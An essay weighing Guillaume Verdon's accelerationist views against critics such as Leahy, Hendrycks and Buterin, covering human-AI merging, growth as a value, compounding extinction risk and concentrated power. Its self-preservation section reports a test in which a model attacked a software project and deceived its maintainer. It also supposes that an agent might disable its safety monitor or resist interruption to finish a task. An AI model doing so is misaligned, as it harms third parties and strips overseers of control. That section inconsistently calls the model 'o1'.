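Verdon sees a trade-off between fitness and what he calls mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. People who never change will go on resembling us but become less fit as the world changes, while people who change fast stay fit but keep less and less of what they started with.

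The genetic route already exists in a mild form. Breeders use models that predict a plant's traits from its genes, and Hsu says that in 2019 his company, Genomic Prediction, produced the first baby screened for traits involving many genes. Verdon wants AI to guide much bigger changes. He gives the example of settling Mars, where the gravity is different. Without engineering, he says, huge numbers of people might have to be born there and suffer before a few proved suited to it.

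A child born in 2027 with better genes will reach adulthood around 2045, while AI developers release new models every few months. Genetic change might make people healthier and cleverer without letting them keep pace with machines.

Merging with AI could be quicker. Verdon told Fridman that humans plus AI is "a very powerful combination" and that it wasn't clear pure AI would beat it. This modest claim is often true at present. Hendrycks replies that a varied group does better only when its members have something to add. A jury may be more accurate than a single expert, but adding toddlers won't improve it. Chess partly supports both men. For years after computers overtook the world champion, a good player working with a program could beat the program alone. Today a person who overrules a top program usually makes its play worse.

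Speed adds to the difficulty. Hendrycks notes that microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so one second for a person could be like 11 days for an AI. This overstates the present gap, since current models can take minutes to work through a hard problem. But if machines come to think much faster than people, the brain will be the slowest part of any merged mind, and the person would have a strong incentive to replace more and more of it, eventually becoming something like an upload.

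Anyone who refuses to merge with machines, or can't afford to, is left on the route that Verdon expects to die out. They might still do well in work where people specifically want a human, such as nursing or music, but this again requires customers who care about humans.

### Self-preservation in present machines

This would be less worrying if machines did not try to preserve themselves. Verdon thinks people who fear AI project onto it the instincts of animals that had to guard against attack. He compared current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories.

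AI models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people whose ancestors had to escape predators, even though the models have no such ancestors themselves. In April 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that training models to imitate humans can give them human-like drives. These may include something like self-preservation, and even a tendency to protect other models.

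The UK AI Security Institute (2026) describes a more concrete case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were turned off, so the test did not reflect ordinary use.

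This makes Verdon's view less reassuring, because a machine with no interest in its own future can still get round obstacles in ways its makers did not expect. It doesn't refute him, since nothing in it suggests that o1 wanted to survive.

A more capable agent could treat its safety monitoring in the same way. If a monitor kept interrupting a long job, the agent might switch the monitor off just to finish.

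Yudkowsky thinks such persistence comes with skill. The chess program Stockfish feels nothing, but it fights for every pawn because that is part of playing well. When developers reward an AI for solving increasingly hard problems, they also reward it for not giving up. Such an AI may resist interruption simply because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

Verdon's plans would also make machines more persistent. On Manifold he said everyone should own a personal AI that keeps learning, and he asked how human culture could come to support the persistence of machines. An AI that learned alongside its owner for years would lack the forgetfulness he finds reassuring in machines.

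Verdon hopes that people and such machines will live in symbiosis, with neither a parasite on the other. Hendrycks considers the same idea using coral, which gives algae shelter and compounds they need, and can receive up to 90% of the organic material they make. People would have little to offer an advanced AI, so he suggests that developers might have to make AIs depend on human wellbeing to work properly. He expects competition to erode that dependence, since an AI without it could do more.

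## Whether growth is the right goal, and how much risk it justifies

Even if civilisation tends to grow and markets draw many people into that growth, someone could still ask why growth is worth wanting, and how large a chance of extinction people should accept to get it sooner.

### Energy as a measure of the good

Verdon thinks effective altruists measure the wrong thing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described their goal as maximising "hedons", or units of pleasure. He said this could lead people to work on reducing the pain of farmed shrimp, which he considers unproductive, or to stimulate their own brains into contentment and then decay. He would rather measure progress by physical energy, an objective quantity that he says "cannot be gamed".

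Power is easier to measure than pleasure, but a government could game the measure by building a thousand power stations and connecting them to heaters in a desert. Verdon's 2026 version multiplies power by the intelligence civilisation gets from each watt, so the heaters would no longer raise the score. But this requires measuring intelligence, which has no agreed unit, so the new version loses much of the objectivity that made energy attractive as a measure.

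His deeper reason is a love of life. He told Fridman that life and consciousness are beautiful, that the process that produced them is good, and that people should keep it going. He believes a civilisation has to "grow or die", and that people cooperate more when resources are growing than when they have to divide a shrinking supply.

This argument gives humans no special place. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat improving humans as the only moral path, and predict that people will come to see that view much as they now see geocentrism. Verdon regards human intelligence as one point in a very large space of possible minds.

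Verdon has a point about substrate. If a machine could suffer exactly as a person does, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore it, and many people who fear AI would agree. But learning from Copernicus that the Earth goes round the Sun gave nobody a reason to care less about the people on it. Even if machines mattered as much as people, that would not oblige people to accept being replaced by them, just as parents would refuse to exchange their children for others who matter equally.

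The standard also depends heavily on Verdon's claim that unconscious minds would lose out in competition. If he is wrong, a galaxy full of active machines but no conscious beings would score very well. Consciousness may well help animals plan and learn, but engineers often achieve the same ability in another way, as they did with aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. Even if conscious minds won, they might be miserable, since pain evolved in animals because it helps them survive.

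### What nature favours and what is good

The founders write in the *Notes* that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are cannot by themselves settle how they ought to be.

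When Fridman raised a similar doubt, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. But people can obey a physical law and still choose what to do, as engineers do when they build aircraft. If growth were as unavoidable as falling, there would be no need for a movement to promote it. Verdon accepts that his law is statistical and that civilisation is not on "stiff rails", so people still have to decide whether to pursue growth, and they can't settle that through physics alone.

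The fairest reading is that Verdon chooses growth as a goal because he thinks the process that created life is good, which is a value judgement rather than a fallacy. Most people value growth for what it has brought, such as the fall in child mortality from more than two in five to about one in twenty-five over two centuries. Someone who values growth for that reason would want to stop it if it were about to kill children.

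Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. In December 2023 he wrote that Verdon supported actions he expected would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon thought this would be good. He added that perhaps 15% of people who used the e/acc label shared that position.

This overstates what Verdon holds, since being indifferent to substrate is not the same as wanting humans to die or predicting that they will. Weeks later he told Fridman that people have a responsibility to the future humans a larger civilisation could support. Mowshowitz later noted that Verdon had briefly conceded that he valued things other than growth. But Mowshowitz is right about the standard itself, because Verdon's measure would go up if machines killed everyone and then tripled civilisation's energy use without becoming less intelligent.

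Émile Torres criticises a wider group of overlapping movements, which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru labelled TESCREAL in 2023, as Mathur recounts in *P(doom)* (2026). They range from transhumanism, which wants to improve humans with technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Torres sees e/acc and the people it calls "doomers" as close relatives, because many on both sides hope that posthumans will spread through space and they differ mainly over risk. This comparison is perceptive, but the criticism is unfair when Torres's broad use of "extinction", which covers people who choose to change, makes Verdon sound as if he were calling for deaths.

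### The debate with Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for almost three hours in ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, released on 3 February 2024. Leahy spent much of the debate questioning Verdon about his values. He began by asking whether any technology should be banned, and Verdon eventually accepted that some might have to be. They then discussed leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades, damaging children's brains, until governments forced it off the market.

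Leahy's next example was a hypothetical device that destroys the universe. Physicists can't rule out that empty space is a "false vacuum", which could collapse to a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Leahy asked whether anyone who discovers how to trigger one should be free to publish the method. Verdon brought up dangerous aliens. He had told Fridman that humans should become formidable quickly, so that no rival could overwhelm them.

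The two men then weighed growth against other values, such as happiness and friendship. Leahy asked whether e/acc should want the vacuum to collapse, given the energy it would release. The question was a little unfair, because a collapse would leave nobody to use that energy. But it shows that Verdon needs to add that the energy must keep supporting life or intelligence, and this condition doesn't come from the physics.

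Verdon said that people like friendship because evolution made them that way. He was probably right about the cause, but the cause of a desire doesn't show whether people ought to act on it. Evolution also gave people a taste for sugar, and many of them decide to resist it.

Leahy and Verdon then discussed AI, war, and whether anyone should publish the designs of an F-16 fighter. Late in the debate, Leahy argued that a civilisation that keeps inventing more powerful things, and cannot reject the worst of them, will eventually destroy itself. Verdon favoured improving institutions but thought it was far too early to restrict AI.

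Some viewers thought Leahy was patiently looking for the real disagreement while Verdon dodged. Others complained that Leahy used hypotheticals to avoid stating his own views and took more than two hours to reach his main argument. Leahy explained afterwards that he wanted to know whether Verdon would restrict AI if it were dangerous, because arguing about the danger would be pointless if he wouldn't. Verdon's answer on banning suggests that he would. If so, they disagree about the evidence and the timing.

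### How repeated risks add up

Leahy's argument about repeated risk can be put into numbers. If step 1 carries a chance r₁ of extinction, step 2 a chance r₂ and so on, and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If each step carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is under 1%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance of survival stays near 98% however many steps there are. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each time, the chance of survival levels off at about 90%. If each risk is 1% larger than the one before (1%, then 1.01%, and so on), the chance of surviving 100 steps drops to about 18%.

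Besides markets, Verdon relies on fault tolerance to lower the risk. The idea comes from his years in quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many quantum bits so that a local fault can't destroy it. He wants power over AI spread out in the same way. But he also told Fridman that the quantum method works only when the individual bits are reliable enough. Otherwise, adding more of them creates more errors than it removes. Leahy in effect thinks civilisation is still below that threshold.

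Fault tolerance also requires somebody to survive the fault. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. AI could become safer in the same way if its failures start small, but not if the first serious failure kills everyone.

Civilisation has survived every invention so far, but this is weaker evidence for optimism than it sounds. If each invention carried a 3% risk of destroying civilisation, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of surviving a hundred of them, so by the usual statistical standard a hundred safe inventions don't rule out a risk of up to about 3% each. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to count the inventions if one had gone badly enough.

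Verdon is right that stagnation has dangers too. However, *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 300,000 years, which implies that the natural risk of extinction is below roughly 1 in 100,000 per year. This risk is a good reason to develop technology over the coming centuries, but it hardly justifies hurrying this decade.

### Why Verdon gives no p(doom)

Verdon told Fridman that evolution biased people towards imagining frightening futures, so anyone who estimates p(doom) is working from a skewed sample. He added that if people could really forecast the future, they would be rich from the stock market. His argument that chaos makes the future hard to predict has some mathematical support. In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate. If the error doubles every day, an error of one part in a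 million grows as large as the quantity being measured in about 20 days.

The objection to precise numbers is reasonable, but chaos makes details much harder to predict than broad tendencies. Anyone can predict that January in London will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the weather there six months ahead. Verdon himself relies on a broad tendency when he says that the laws of physics are the one guide we have and that they favour growth. Yudkowsky could say that his prediction, that an AI with no concern for people would take what they need, is also about a broad tendency. If chaos rules out confident pessimism, it also rules out confidence that people will do well.

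Verdon also makes rough estimates when it suits him, as when he said that horrors from concentrated power have a "much higher likelihood" than scenarios from science fiction. He asks pessimists for a chain of events leading to doom, with a probability for each link, and says he usually finds a link that is very unlikely. The test is useful, but many different chains could end in disaster, and their probabilities add up. The same test should apply to his preferred future. If it needed six things to go right, each with an independent 80% chance, it would have about a 26% chance of happening that way.

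Verdon doubts that AI will take off suddenly. He distinguishes exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x, it doubles at regular intervals forever. If it grows at a rate proportional to x², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and x becomes infinite in a finite time. Verdon expects "one big exponential", which the speed of light will eventually limit. He also thinks a human-level AI would struggle to build nanobots quickly, because learning to control matter takes many resource-intensive simulations or experiments.

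This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could magically invent things overnight, but a much weaker one against danger in general. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. An AI could also do enormous harm with software and existing factories, without inventing anything in a laboratory.

Verdon's other reason for resisting talk of doom is hyperstition, the idea that believing in a future can help bring it about. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a recording of a live Twitter discussion, he says that friends of friends in effective altruism had become depressed about the future, and that some had taken their own lives. Fear can also bring about what people fear. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they worried about Google controlling AI, and it went on to speed up the AI race. But whether a warning helps depends on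 how people respond. Fear of floods leads people to build dykes, and fear of the millennium bug led companies to fix their software.

### Concentrated power

Verdon told Fridman that if a few companies and a government controlled AI between them, they might even convince the public that AI had never existed. He called this kind of future the "darkest timeline". On AlphaGrowth he argued that people without their own AI could not resist an authority that used AI to steer them, and asked who would keep such an authority in check. He also doubts that any central body would ever declare AI safe, because nobody can prove that a very complicated system has no chance of doing something terrible.

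These are strong arguments, and history contains many more examples of tyranny than of machine takeover. But Verdon fears what Bostrom calls a singleton, which could be a single AI as well as a single government. When Fridman asked Verdon whether an AI could become the dictator, he answered that one central mind has never been the best way to run anything, because it couldn't absorb all the information. He expects AI to break up into many smaller systems that communicate.

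That may be true of how the work gets done, but a million copies of one model could work separately and still have the same goals. Splitting up an AI prevents a singleton only if the parts have different goals and can stop one another.

Giving everyone powerful AI is also dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. If one person in a million would use it to make a plague, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Much of the disagreement over AI policy depends on whether people fear tyranny or anarchy more.

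### Buterin's alternative

According to 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin's November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" won praise from both accelerationists and people terrified of AI. It proposes d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised. The essay argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and avoid those that give one group control over everyone else.

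Buterin agrees with Verdon that technology has mostly been very good and that handing AI to a small group would be dangerous. But he treats superintelligence as a special case because it would be a new kind of mind that could replace humans as the dominant species, and he has put the chance of doom at roughly 10%. Like Verdon, he thinks merging with machines may be how people keep real control over their future. Verdon called Buterin's d/acc a fork of e/acc that looks for a middle ground with AI safety.

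Their debate first aired in March, as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). It covered open-source software, open hardware and running AI on one's own devices, all of which fit both men's wish for decentralisation. They disagreed about whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he does not oppose artificial general intelligence but thinks it would be safer arriving in eight years than in four. He also argued that more computing power can't speed up the kind of progress that takes account of people's individual circumstances.

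About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a four-year delay would lose about 250 million lives, or 3% of the people alive. If only lives count, the delay is justified when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points. On Buterin's estimate of that chance, the delay would have to remove about a third of the risk.

Verdon also appeals to the future humans that a bigger civilisation could support. Counting them makes the case for waiting much stronger, because a four-year delay loses almost nothing out of a possible billion years, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The best reply is that growth compounds, so at 3% a year, a civilisation that starts four years late is always about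 11% smaller than it would otherwise have been. But the gap stays that large only while growth is exponential, and Verdon accepts that the speed of light will end exponential growth.

His better objection is that somebody would have to enforce the delay. He told Fridman that slowing down isn't really an option, and on AlphaGrowth he said that hardware locks for governments would be "really awful". Buterin proposed something similar in January 2025, as a fallback if making people liable for harm proved too weak. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needs new signatures every week from three international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold the signatures, cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

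The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so a government couldn't switch off its rivals' computers and keep its own running. That partly addresses Verdon's worry about who checks the authority. The signatories would still hold a great deal of power, and they would need some way to stop a country from building chips without the lock.
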